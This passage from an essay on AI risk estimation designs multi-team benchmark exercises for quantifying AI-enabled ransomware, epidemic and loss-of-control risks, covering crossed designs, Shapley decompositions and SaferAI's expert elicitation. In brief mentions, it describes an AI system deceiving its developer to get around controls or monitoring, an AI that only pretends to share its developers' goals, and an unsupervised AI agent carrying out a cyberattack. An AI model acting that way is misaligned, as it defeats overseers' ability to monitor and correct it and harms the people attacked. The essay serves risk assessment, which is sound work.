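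The middle of the distribution widened at the second stage largely because many teams didn't follow the common design exactly. Only 20% to 25% of teams matched every part of the definition of who counted as affected by the programme, although some of the mismatches were tiny. So the second stage partly measured how well teams followed written instructions. Organisers of an AI exercise could reduce this by sending out the shared model as a working file and checking that every team can reproduce a test answer.

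A bigger problem is that people learn between stages. The teams in Menkveld and colleagues' study received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five highest-rated papers, and could revise their results each time. Nobody imposed a common method, but the interquartile range still fell by 47%. If the distribution kept its shape, the variance fell by 72%, almost as much as it did with the shared model in the invented example. If an organiser had imposed a model between stages, they might well have attributed this fall to the model.

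Huntington-Klein and Portner randomly assigned two-thirds of their researchers to peer review and found no effect on the variation. But their reviewers worked in pairs, most researchers submitted no revision, and nobody was shown a set of top-rated papers. Teams in an AI exercise would probably discuss each other's models at length, so I expect the effect to be closer to that in the finance study.

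A control group could help separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of meeting and revising. Some teams would attend the same meetings and revise their own models, while the rest received the shared model, and the organisers would compare how much disagreement fell in each group. This needs more teams, which are already scarce. To avoid needing extra teams, the organisers could instead collect every team's model and inputs at the start and run each model on the other teams' inputs themselves.

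### Why the order matters, and the crossed design

In the emergency pump example, only Team B's tree includes a shared cause of failure, and each of Team B's input values is twice Team A's. The organisers can swap the inputs by running each team's values through both trees.

| | Team A's inputs | Team B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's tree | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Team B's tree | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |

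Team B's risk estimate is 14 times Team A's. If the organisers start from Team A's estimate and switch to Team B's tree first, the estimate rises by a factor of 6, and switching the inputs raises it by a further factor of 2.3. The tree then accounts for 68% of the gap on the log scale. If they switch the inputs first, the estimate rises by a factor of 4, and switching the tree raises it by a further factor of 3.5, so the tree accounts for 47% of the gap.

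The two answers differ because the tree and the inputs interact. Doubling the pumps' failure rate quadruples the risk in Team A's tree but matters much less in Team B's, where the shared cause accounts for most of the risk. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average the two answers, which attributes 58% of the disagreement to the tree. A staged exercise follows only one order, so it can't produce this average. Its result also depends on whose tree the organisers impose, because the teams' estimates differ by a factor of 4 in Team A's tree and 2.3 in Team B's.

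In a full crossed design, the organisers run every team's inputs through every compatible structure, so five teams would produce 25 results. They can then describe the logged result for structure $i$ and inputs $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the structure, $\beta_j$ is the effect of the inputs, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the two separate effects can't explain. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance.

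Climate scientists already measure sources of disagreement in a similar way. Effenberger and Knutti (2026), in *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate models*, analysed 31 of the 36 possible pairings of six global models with six regional ones. The choice of regional model explained most of the variation in historical sunlight, but the choice of global model explained most of the variation in projected changes in wind speed, except in the mountains. In an AI exercise, structure might likewise matter a lot for the baseline and much less for the uplift, so the organisers should analyse the two separately.

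With only one run of each pairing, Effenberger and Knutti couldn't separate interactions between the models from random variation in the simulated climate. This would be less of a problem for AI risk models, because the organisers could repeat a Monte Carlo simulation until the random variation was negligible, leaving a remainder that was almost entirely interaction. They would still have to watch for related models, which can make the spread look too narrow. For example, if five teams all adapted SaferAI's template, their models would not have five independent structures.

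Crossing also produces combinations that nobody believes in. Huntington-Klein and Portner note that simulations of many analytical choices treat all combinations equally. A team may have chosen a high value for one step because its model left out another step, and putting that value into a fuller model would count the same danger twice.

Some models are too different for teams to swap inputs between them. Jackson and colleagues describe the PRA for AI framework, in which assessors trace routes from an AI system's characteristics to harm and assign the results to risk bands. Another team can't use a band as the probability of a step in its own tree. A team that judges the total risk directly has no separate inputs to swap, and the ASSURANCE coordinators had to give up on swapping inputs because their teams' models contained different events.

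Inputs can also look compatible when they aren't. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts estimate the chance of completing each step of an attack given success in the previous step. Those values give the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not the chance of completing one step given success in any other. A team whose model put the steps in a different order would need new judgements from the same experts.

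The organisers could handle this by crossing only at a coarser level. Most models of deliberate misuse can probably produce a number of attackers, a number of attempts, a chance of success and a loss per success, even if they reach these figures differently. If a model can't produce them, the organisers should leave its row of the table empty and compare only its total.

### Disagreement between teams and doubt within them

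Organisers can also compare each team's stated uncertainty with the spread between teams' estimates. Suppose each team in the invented example gives a 90% interval from a tenth of its estimate to ten times its estimate, which is slightly wider than Righetti's. On the log scale, the variance within each team is then 0.37. The variance between teams at the own-model stage is 1.25, more than three times as large, so a reader who saw only one team's interval would badly underestimate the disagreement.

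Menkveld and colleagues made this comparison with real teams. For the hypothesis about market efficiency, the teams' typical standard error implied an interquartile range of 3.4 percentage points. The actual range across teams was 6.7 points, about twice as wide. Most teams also underestimated how much results would differ across teams.

At the shared-model stage of the invented example, the variance between teams falls to 0.27, below the variance of 0.37 within them. The intervals may still be the right width, because teams that rely on the same evidence can all be wrong in the same direction, and each team's interval has to cover that shared error even though it creates no disagreement.

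Team 1's interval runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and Team 5's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The intervals don't overlap, so if both teams are estimating the same quantity, at least one interval must miss the true value. Two teams whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time would give non-overlapping intervals at most a fifth of the time. The organisers should first check whether the teams read the specification differently. If they didn't, at least one team has probably overlooked something or is overconfident, although we can't tell which from the intervals. Overlap is only limited evidence of agreement, because a team can overlap with everyone by giving a very wide interval.

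The SaferAI study also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider intervals, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between distance from the average and interval width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across its nine experts. Organisers could calculate this correlation for each risk factor to find teams that are both far from the others and very confident.

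Anyone combining the teams' estimates should be careful about using their stated intervals as weights. *From Many to One* (2021), on combining the results of geophysical models, proposes an analysis of variance that allows each team a different variance and weights the teams' output to reach one consensus estimate. In an AI exercise, the main evidence of a team's precision would be its own stated interval, so this kind of weighting would give overconfident teams more influence.

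### Finding the risk factor behind a gap

Once two teams use the same model, the organisers can trace a gap between them to particular risk factors. The Shapley value, from game theory, extends the averaging used for the pumps to any number of factors. The organisers start with Team A's values and switch to Team B's one factor at a time, recording how much each switch changes the logarithm of the risk. They repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each factor. These averages always add up to the whole gap.

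If the model multiplies its factors, the order makes no difference. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of the ratio between its two values, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out. SaferAI used this to compare risk with and without AI, but it works equally well for comparing two teams. In this invented example, Team A's figures are those of the ransomware baseline.

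| Risk factor | Team A | Team B | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of success | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 | 1.00 |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $1 billion | 25 | 1.40 |

The loss per success is the best place to start a discussion, because agreeing on a value for it would shrink the gap between the teams' totals from a factor of 25 to 2.5. If they agreed only on the chance of success, the gap would grow to a factor of 50, because that disagreement currently offsets part of the others. Two teams with identical totals could have large disagreements that cancel out, so organisers should do this calculation even for teams that seem to agree.

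Models with OR branches need the full averaging, which a computer can do quickly. Ten risk factors have over three million possible orders, but the model only has to be run on the 1,024 combinations of the two teams' values.

Each source's contribution depends on how the organisers summarise each factor, for example by its mean or its median. SaferAI used means, and some factors appeared to reduce the risk when attackers had AI. This was partly because its LLM-simulated experts (language models prompted to answer as particular kinds of expert) often gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than those in the baseline, which lowered the mean even when they expected AI to make little difference. Two teams with the same best guess could have different means for the same reason, so repeating the calculation with medians would be sensible.

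A factor that makes every team uncertain may not be the one that makes their estimates differ. SaferAI measured how much each factor contributes to uncertainty using Borgonovo's delta indices, which show how much the distribution of total risk changes once a factor's value is known. All four main factors contributed about equally. That result might help a funder decide what to research, but it wouldn't explain why one team's total is 25 times another's.

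Analysts can use Sobol' indices or Shapley effects to explain the variance across all the teams at once. Iooss and Prieur (2017) compare the two in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. A first-order Sobol' index is the share of the variance that a factor explains by itself, and a total index adds its interactions with other factors. These indices are easy to interpret when the factors are independent, but in a benchmark exercise the factors probably won't be, since a team that expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more harm.

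Suppose the logs of those two factors each have a variance of 0.25 across teams, with a correlation of 0.8. The log of their product then has a variance of 0.9. Each factor has a first-order index of 90%, because knowing one reveals a lot about the other, and a total index of only 10%, because little uncertainty about either remains once the other is known. Shapley effects split the shared contribution between the factors, giving each 50%. Iooss and Prieur show that Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to one, even when the inputs are correlated.

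Five teams are far too few to estimate the correlations among ten risk factors. In a small exercise, the organisers would learn more by breaking down the gap between each pair of teams' estimates, which requires no assumptions about how other teams would have answered.

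## First stage: one threat model, and each team's own risk model of it

Measuring disagreement in these ways only makes sense if every team estimates the same quantity. Published AI risk estimates are mostly of different quantities, because their definitions of harm differ so much.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do between late 2025 and late 2030. Catastrophic outcomes in their survey included those that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of LEAP, its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. One question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people today) within five years.

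California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the number of people at 100. SaferAI's cyber models have no threshold and estimate expected loss in dollars per year.

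The highest of these death thresholds is about 16 million times the lowest. Adjusting for size wouldn't make the estimates comparable, because the definitions also include different routes to harm. The table applies the definitions to three invented events.

| Event | Over a million deaths or $100 billion | Over 10% of humanity | SB 53 | SaferAI's cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI in 5,000 ransomware attacks, which cost $2 billion in total | No | No | No, because there is no single large incident | $2 billion |
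| An AI agent that nobody is supervising carries out one cyberattack, which costs $2 billion | No | No | Yes | Outside the scenarios, which all have a human attacker |
| Terrorists get expert-level help from an AI system and cause an epidemic that kills 2 million people | Yes | No | Yes | Outside the scenarios |

SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when an AI system acts without meaningful human oversight, so a single ransomware attack directed by people would probably fall outside the law even if it cost $2 billion.

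People answering the same survey can also have this problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have pictured different routes to the same level of harm, and that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime, which they list as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their categories also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities". Two experts who both answer 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

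### Writing the specification

The specification should settle seven things before any team starts work. The table gives possible wording for an exercise on ransomware.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Worldwide cost of ransomware attacks on firms with fewer than 250 staff, including ransoms, repairs and lost business |
| Period | The calendar year 2028 |
| Actors | Organised criminal groups, excluding states and lone amateurs |
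| AI capability | One named AI system, with the same test results and the same access for every team |
| Safeguards | Attackers can use the system without restrictions |
| Defenders' response | Firms keep the defences they had on 1 January 2027 |
| Baseline | The same year and the same kinds of attacker, but with no benefit from AI |

**Outcome and period.** An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean a loss of exactly $1 billion every year or a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $200 billion. The yearly chance of losing more than $100 billion is zero in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Organisers should therefore ask for both the expected loss and the probability of exceeding one or two thresholds. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer such probabilities, and that its method of asking experts for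 a best guess and a range probably handles extreme losses badly.

The period matters because converting an estimate from one period to another assumes a steady risk. A 10% chance over five years equals 2.1% a year if every year is equally dangerous, but few people who worry about AI expect that. A team that thinks most of the danger comes in the fifth year would give a much lower estimate for the first.

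**AI capability.** Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system by the hardest test task it can solve more than 90% of the time, then ask experts to infer what else it could do. The LEAP survey instead describes scenarios for the whole world. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The test task is more precise, but each expert has to make a large inference from it on their own. Giving the teams a real system to examine would reduce that problem, but the results would be less informative about future systems.

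In either case, the specification should avoid phrases like "current AI". SaferAI's estimates for the state of the art refer to October 2025 and will badly mislead anyone who reads them as describing AI in December 2026.

**Safeguards.** SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a system anyone can download. Saeri and colleagues used a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations keep their existing practices but add no further protections against AI risks. If existing safeguards stop some attackers, a team using that scenario should get a lower risk estimate than SaferAI, even if the two agree about everything else.

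**Defenders' response** can determine whether AI raises or lowers the estimated risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites a study in which 54% of people clicked on AI-generated phishing messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. The same researchers found that an AI system could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If nobody uses the detector, AI makes phishing 4.5 times as successful. If everyone uses it and blocks whatever it flags, 2.75% of the AI-generated messages get through and about 1.5% of those sent succeed, which is an eighth of the traditional rate.

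Neither extreme is realistic, since attackers would adapt and many small firms would never install the detector. Two teams could choose different points between the extremes without saying so, and then disagree about whether AI raises the risk at all. SaferAI holds defences constant, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

**Baseline.** Many AI companies judge a new system by how much risk it adds beyond that of the AI systems already available. The white paper on thresholds warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. For example, if three releases in a row each raise the risk by 20%, the total risk rises by 73%, though no single comparison shows more than a 20% increase.

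A baseline without AI avoids this, but nobody can observe it any more. The white paper reports about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. A team that uses the later figure starts with a baseline about four times as high, and has probably already counted some of the effect of AI. SaferAI mostly uses data from before criminals adopted AI widely, which avoids counting that effect but misses whatever else has changed since.

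### Choosing the threat

AI-assisted ransomware is the easiest candidate for the threat model. Police forces, government agencies and security companies publish figures on it, although attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often don't disclose successful attacks. Analysts also share a catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, which has 14 categories called tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. Teams that label the steps in their risk models with these tactics can match them with other teams' steps afterwards, which the ASSURANCE teams couldn't do with their lists of events.

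Experts also seem to know enough about cyberattacks to notice bad inputs. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and the cybersecurity expert they asked to review it objected to all three. One reviewer isn't much evidence, and we don't know how subtle the changes were, but it's hard to see how anyone could run the same check on a model of losing control of AI.

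The drawback is that ransomware isn't a catastrophe. If teams agreed about it, that would show that the procedures work where data are fairly good, but it would give little evidence of whether the teams would agree on rarer and more extreme events.

A human-caused epidemic would clearly be catastrophic, but the historical record barely constrains estimates of its yearly risk. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit. If there had been no such epidemic in 50 years, for example, any constant yearly risk below about 6% would be consistent with the record at the 95% level, so estimates of 0.1% and 3% would both fit.

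The organisers would also have to keep sensitive detail out of the exercise. They could ask only for broad quantities, such as the number of people who might try, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does, but this would hide some of the structural choices that the own-model stage is meant to reveal. For example, two teams might agree that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds but disagree about why the other 999 fail.

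Loss of control has no precedent, and analysts disagree about what steps would lead to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An engineer can list the ways a pump fails, but an AI system might find a way around its safeguards that nobody had listed.

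That makes loss of control the threat for which independent models would be most revealing, but also the one where the results would be hardest to interpret. It would help to begin with a narrower event, such as one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state within 15 days under SB 53. These include an AI system deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Teams could estimate how many of these incidents developers will report in a year, and eventually compare their estimates with the anonymised totals that California will publish from 2027, although developers have some room to decide what counts as "materially" higher.

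The best plan is probably to run an exercise on ransomware first, mainly to test the procedures, and then one on an epidemic, using only broad quantities. An exercise on loss of control could stop after the own-model stage if the teams' models have too little in common.

### The risk models that teams could bring

**SaferAI's scenario method** has six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, break each one into risk factors, estimate the baseline, choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each level of AI capability would change the factors, and combine the answers. The four main factors are attackers, attempts, chance of success and loss per success, as in the first ransomware example.

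Choosing the scenarios already involves a lot of judgement. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible scenarios in their example. SaferAI modelled nine, favouring those that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI. The total for these nine covers only part of cybercrime, and another team could reasonably have picked a different nine.

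The analysts then decide which of the 14 tactics to include. They leave out a tactic if an attack could succeed without it, or if another part of the model already covers it. They can also split a tactic into specific techniques. If the attacker can try several techniques in one attack, the analysts use an OR. If the attacker only has time for one, they use what SaferAI calls a CHOICE. In the earlier example, an attacker who could try both a phishing email (0.3) and a software flaw (0.2) got in with probability 0.44. If the attacker only had time for one of them, the probability would be at most 0.3, so a team that used an OR by mistake would overestimate it by almost half.

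Splitting steps up gives experts narrower questions, which Murray and colleagues argue are easier to answer and show where AI makes a difference. But a detailed model inevitably misses some routes that an expert answering a broader question might have allowed for. Experts answering narrow questions may also imagine different attacks, and the product of their answers can then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

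**The Bayesian network for cyber risk thresholds**, from the white paper by Jackson and Raman's group, starts from a risk threshold instead of an attack. The analysts split a statement such as "AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond" into measurable variables. In their phishing example, variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

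Defences therefore have their own place in the network, and analysts can change them directly. However, the network needs many inputs. If a variable has four possible states and depends on three others with three states each, the analysts need a separate distribution for each of 27 combinations. The four probabilities in each distribution add up to one, so the analysts have to estimate only three of them, which makes 81 numbers in total for this variable.

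The white paper suggests filling gaps in the data with expert judgement, and treating each judgement as a small set of observations. Suppose an expert says that 10% of attempts succeed, and the analysts give this the weight of 20 cases. If they then observe 30 successes in 100 real attempts, the combined estimate is (2 + 30)/120, or about 27%. With a weight of 200 cases, it would be about 17%. The white paper proposes basing the weight on the expert's confidence, so an overconfident expert's judgement could easily outweigh the data.

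The network is only an illustration so far. Its designers say there is no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities, so a team using this approach would have to invent one during the exercise.

**The banded method** of Wisakanto and colleagues starts from the AI system. Assessors go through its capabilities, its knowledge of different fields and the tools and access it has, and trace how each could lead to harm. This may turn up dangers that a team starting from known criminals would miss. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the assessors estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario with the formula

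$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities would be unjustified for events with little or no historical data.

This is sensible for rare events but awkward for ransomware. The specification has already fixed the AI's capability, so the first probability is 1. Some criminals will certainly misuse the system and some victims will lose money, so the other two are also close to 1. Almost all the information is then in the severity band. In the first ransomware example, AI raised the expected loss from $40 million to $90 million a year. If one band runs from $10 million to $100 million, both figures fall inside it, and the answer doesn't show the effect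 of AI.

**Conversions of capability results** start from a test result. Murray and colleagues describe two separate analyses that do this for biological risk, one by Righetti and one by Halstead and Righetti. They suppose, for instance, that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can complete a difficult laboratory task, and estimate how much this would raise the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

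A team could do the same for ransomware, using a trial in which computing students try to break into a test network. The initial success rate would matter a great deal, because a rise of 10 percentage points triples the number of capable students if it starts from 5%, but increases it by only a fifth if it starts from 50%. The team would also have to decide how students compare with criminals, and whether people who gain the ability to carry out an attack would want to use it.

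**A bowtie model** is a diagram with one event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may prevent the event, and those on the right may limit the damage. In June 2026 a group of analysts published a bowtie model of humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six causes, such as an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and six consequences, such as the collapse of infrastructure.

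To calculate the chance of losing control, the analysts multiply the probability of each cause by the probabilities that its barriers fail, then add the six results. They get a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is narrow partly because they treat the barriers as independent, so high and low values tend to cancel out.

Assuming independence can also make the central estimate too low, as it did with the emergency pumps. If a cause has a 20% probability and each of three barriers against it fails half the time, the chance of losing control by this route is 2.5% if the barriers fail independently. It is 10% if they always fail together because each depends on the AI being unable to deceive people.

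On the right-hand side, the analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and describe it as the severity if control is lost, but their formula also multiplies by the probability of losing control. Dividing by that probability, 12.8%, gives more than 14, which is off the scale because the calculation adds up six consequences that could happen together. Another team couldn't compare its estimate of deaths or dollars with this score.

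### The same ransomware attack in each model

Teams using these approaches would already disagree before they had entered any numbers. The table shows how each one might treat AI-assisted ransomware.

| Approach | Starting point | Where AI has its effect | Natural form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario method | A type of attacker, target and attack | Any of the four factors | Expected loss per year |
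| Bayesian network | A risk threshold | Variables for attack and defence | Probability of crossing the threshold |
| Banded method | The AI system's characteristics | The route from capability to harm | A likelihood band and a severity band |
| Capability conversion | A test result | The share of people who can carry out an attack | Increase in the yearly risk |
| Bowtie | A central event, such as criminals taking over a firm's network | Causes and barriers | Probability of the event, with a score for its consequences |
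| Direct judgement | The question in the specification | Wherever the experts think it matters | Whatever the organisers ask for |

The teams might not even choose the same way into the victim's systems. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario for small firms, the attackers exploit a flaw in internet-facing software. The published Bayesian network models phishing emails instead. If AI is much better at writing emails than at finding software flaws, or vice versa, two teams that modelled different routes would disagree about the uplift even if both made good estimates.

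Teams might also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SaferAI's scenario involves "double extortion", in which criminals encrypt a firm's files and also threaten to publish stolen data. In SaferAI's model, each included step either succeeds or fails, and a failure at any step ends the attack. But SaferAI's analysts mention that Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for double extortion, increasingly just steals the data, so another team might count an attack as successful even if the encryption fails.

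The baseline in the first ransomware example shows how much this could matter. Out of 10,000 attempts, 2,000 gain administrator rights and 400 of those encrypt the files, causing a loss of $40 million. A team that counted only attacks ending in encryption would record no loss from the other 1,600. Suppose that in half of those cases the criminals steal data anyway, and each theft costs the firm $50,000. A team that included these thefts would add another $40 million. Its estimate would be twice the first team's, even if the two teams agreed on every probability they had in common.

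Backups are another example. A team with a bowtie model would probably show them as a barrier on the right-hand side. In SaferAI's model they would mostly affect the loss per success, since a firm with good backups may recover cheaply. A team could easily count them in both places, or leave them out because it assumed they were covered elsewhere.

None of the published models allows for much feedback. For example, if AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals may take them up, and the losses may then persuade firms to spend more on security. SaferAI treats its main factors as independent, apart from their shared dependence on the AI's capability. Modeling more connections would require experts to estimate how strong they are, adding to an already heavy workload.

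To make these differences visible, each team should hand in a diagram of its model, a definition of every variable and a list of the routes to harm that it considered but left out. The white paper on Bayesian networks suggests several tests of a model's validity, including whether it covers all the important variables. No single team can be sure that its model does, so the organisers could merge the teams' lists and ask each team to explain its omissions before any team changes its model.

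This is also a reason to have teams build models instead of reviewing one. SaferAI's experts reviewed finished baseline models, and SaferAI acknowledges this may have drawn their estimates towards the existing figures. It suggests that several experts could build models separately and then work towards a consensus. The organisers of a benchmark exercise would want to record the separate models before the teams began working towards one.

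### Asking for the total directly

Some people think these models are a poor way to estimate AI risk. The reader who challenged SaferAI in the exchange described earlier preferred to ask experts for the total, partly because they can allow for attackers rushing into a profitable business, defenders responding, the easiest victims running out or governments stepping in. A simple multiplication leaves all of this out. He argued that capturing such major considerations matters more than having a process that others can follow.

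SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. It pointed to a standard textbook that cites three studies, from 1988 to 1996, as evidence that breaking a question down produces better estimates. But it acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to models like these. Even if people answer the narrow questions well, the model can still combine their answers into a wrong total.

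SaferAI's stronger argument is that a total by itself doesn't show where the risk comes from. A company deciding whether to pay for better email filters or better backups needs to know which would reduce the loss more. Experts could explain their reasoning in words, but others would find it harder to check whether those reasons add up to the total.

The evidence doesn't settle which approach is more accurate, so the organisers should include both. As with the other methods, at least two teams should use direct judgement. These teams should get the same specification as everyone else, work for about the same length of time and write down their reasons. If they spent an afternoon on their estimates while the modelling teams spent a month, any difference in the results could come from the difference in effort rather than the method.

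With little extra effort, every modelling team could write down a direct estimate before it starts building its model. Comparing the two estimates within each team would partly cancel out differences in the members' general optimism or pessimism. However, a team might adjust its model until the result matches its first guess. Sealing the guesses wouldn't prevent this, since each team knows its own, but the organisers could check saved copies of each version of the model to see whether late changes all moved the result towards that guess.

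The organisers also need a way to compare direct estimates with the models. Suppose a direct team estimates the yearly loss with AI at $300 million, while a team using the scenario method estimates $90 million. The organisers could show the direct team a diagram of the other team's model, without its numbers, and ask how much of the $300 million comes from attacks that the diagram covers. If the answer is $100 million, the teams roughly agree about those attacks, and most of the gap comes from things the model leaves out, such as data theft without encryption. If the answer is $280 million, they disagree about the values inside the model, and giving everyone the same model won't make their estimates agree.

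## Second stage: one risk model, different estimators

In the second stage, all teams use the same risk model, which settles which steps an attack involves and whether stolen data counts as a loss. The teams can still disagree about the values and how to combine them. The closest existing work on an AI threat model is probably SaferAI's ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts filled in the values in SaferAI's risk model of attacks on small firms, and a language model then did the same in the roles of five invented experts.

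### From nine experts' answers to one distribution

The experts gave values for ten risk factors, including the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing various steps, the ransom and the cost of recovery. SaferAI supplied a baseline value for each factor, along with five tasks of increasing difficulty from a capability benchmark. The experts then estimated what the value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every benchmark task up to the difficulty of the first, then of the second, and so on. The tasks were Cybench puzzles for some factors and, for others, came from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

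Each expert therefore had to answer 50 questions and give a reason for each answer. They followed the two-round procedure that Murray and colleagues set out, and superforecasters ran the online discussion between the rounds.

SaferAI then turned each answer into a probability distribution. Suppose the baseline is 10 criminal groups, and an expert's best guess with AI is 20. The expert is 90% confident that the number lies between 10 and 60. SaferAI treats the best guess as the most likely value, because studies suggest that this is what experts tend to report, and fits a PERT distribution. This is a single hump with a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$, and its mean is

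$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A single-peaked distribution from 5 to 95 fits this expert's answers reasonably well. Its mean is 30, which is 50% higher than the best guess, so becoming less sure about the upper end raises the expected loss even if the expert's best guess stays the same. SaferAI uses a beta distribution for probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1.

In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This raises the average considerably when one expert is consistently pessimistic. Suppose eight experts think AI multiplies the number of groups, the attempts and the loss per attack by 1.5 each, and a ninth thinks it multiplies each by 5. The eight each get a total of 3.4 times the baseline and the ninth gets 125 times, for an average of about 17. If the computer picked an expert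 separately for each factor, the average would be only 6.7.

SaferAI's results are similarly skewed. The mean total from the human experts was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values raised it substantially.

The combined distribution also blends each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts into one curve, so a benchmark exercise would need the nine experts' totals separately. SaferAI's procedure already produces these totals because each draw belongs to one expert. Publishing nine curves next to the combined one would therefore take very little extra work.

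### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the loss, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same.

Part of this is arithmetic, as SaferAI points out. If a step succeeds 40% of the time without AI, AI can make it at most 2.5 times as likely to succeed, but the increase in the number of criminals has no such limit. Part of it is probably real, because a benchmark made of security puzzles provides little evidence about how many people will take up ransomware.

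The smaller disagreements about probabilities still matter because they compound from step to step. Organisers should therefore check whether a team's estimates are consistently high or low, as well as which factor has the widest spread.

Few of the experts seem to have widened their ranges much when they disagreed with the group. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of their ranges averaged only 0.38 across experts, and went from 0.08 to 0.8. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as confident when disagreeing with everybody as when agreeing with them. That expert may still have been right and the other eight wrong.

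The higher correlations may also be inflated, because SaferAI measured distance and width in each factor's own units. If it pooled dollar amounts with probabilities, the dollar answers would have had both the largest distances and the widest ranges, which would raise every estimator's correlation. Calculating the correlation on logarithms, or separately for each factor, would avoid this.

### Odd answers, and who would notice them

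SaferAI reports two strange sets of answers. One expert gave a value about a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave one factor the same value for all five tasks, as if the AI's capability made no difference.

A second team would have noticed the low value as soon as the organisers put the two teams' figures side by side. If everyone else thought AI would double that factor, this expert's low value would make their total a sixth of what it would otherwise have been. A simple rule in the spreadsheet could also have flagged both cases, but it couldn't have shown whether they were slips or unusual opinions. AI tools might hinder some attackers, for instance by misleading them, and the language model gave this kind of reason for several low estimates in SaferAI's other scenarios. Someone might also reasonably think that an AI system's score on security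 puzzles has no bearing on how many criminals there are. The main benefit of a second team is that somebody would have a reason to ask whether the expert meant the value they gave.

Asking participants how they understood the question can change the results. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which SaferAI tried the method on a single risk factor. After the workshop, the researchers talked to the participants, found that two had misread the question, and removed their answers. In a benchmark exercise, the organisers should talk to the teams before anyone has seen the totals. Otherwise, they might be tempted to question only the outliers, and would miss any team that misread the question but gave an estimate close to the others.

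### Two groups that reached different conclusions

The pilot also gives the best evidence for keeping teams apart. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware, given that it has got into a large company's systems by email. The baseline was 25%. The organisers split the experts into two groups, spread people from the same organisation across them, and gave both groups the same material. For each task, the experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group for five minutes, and revised it.

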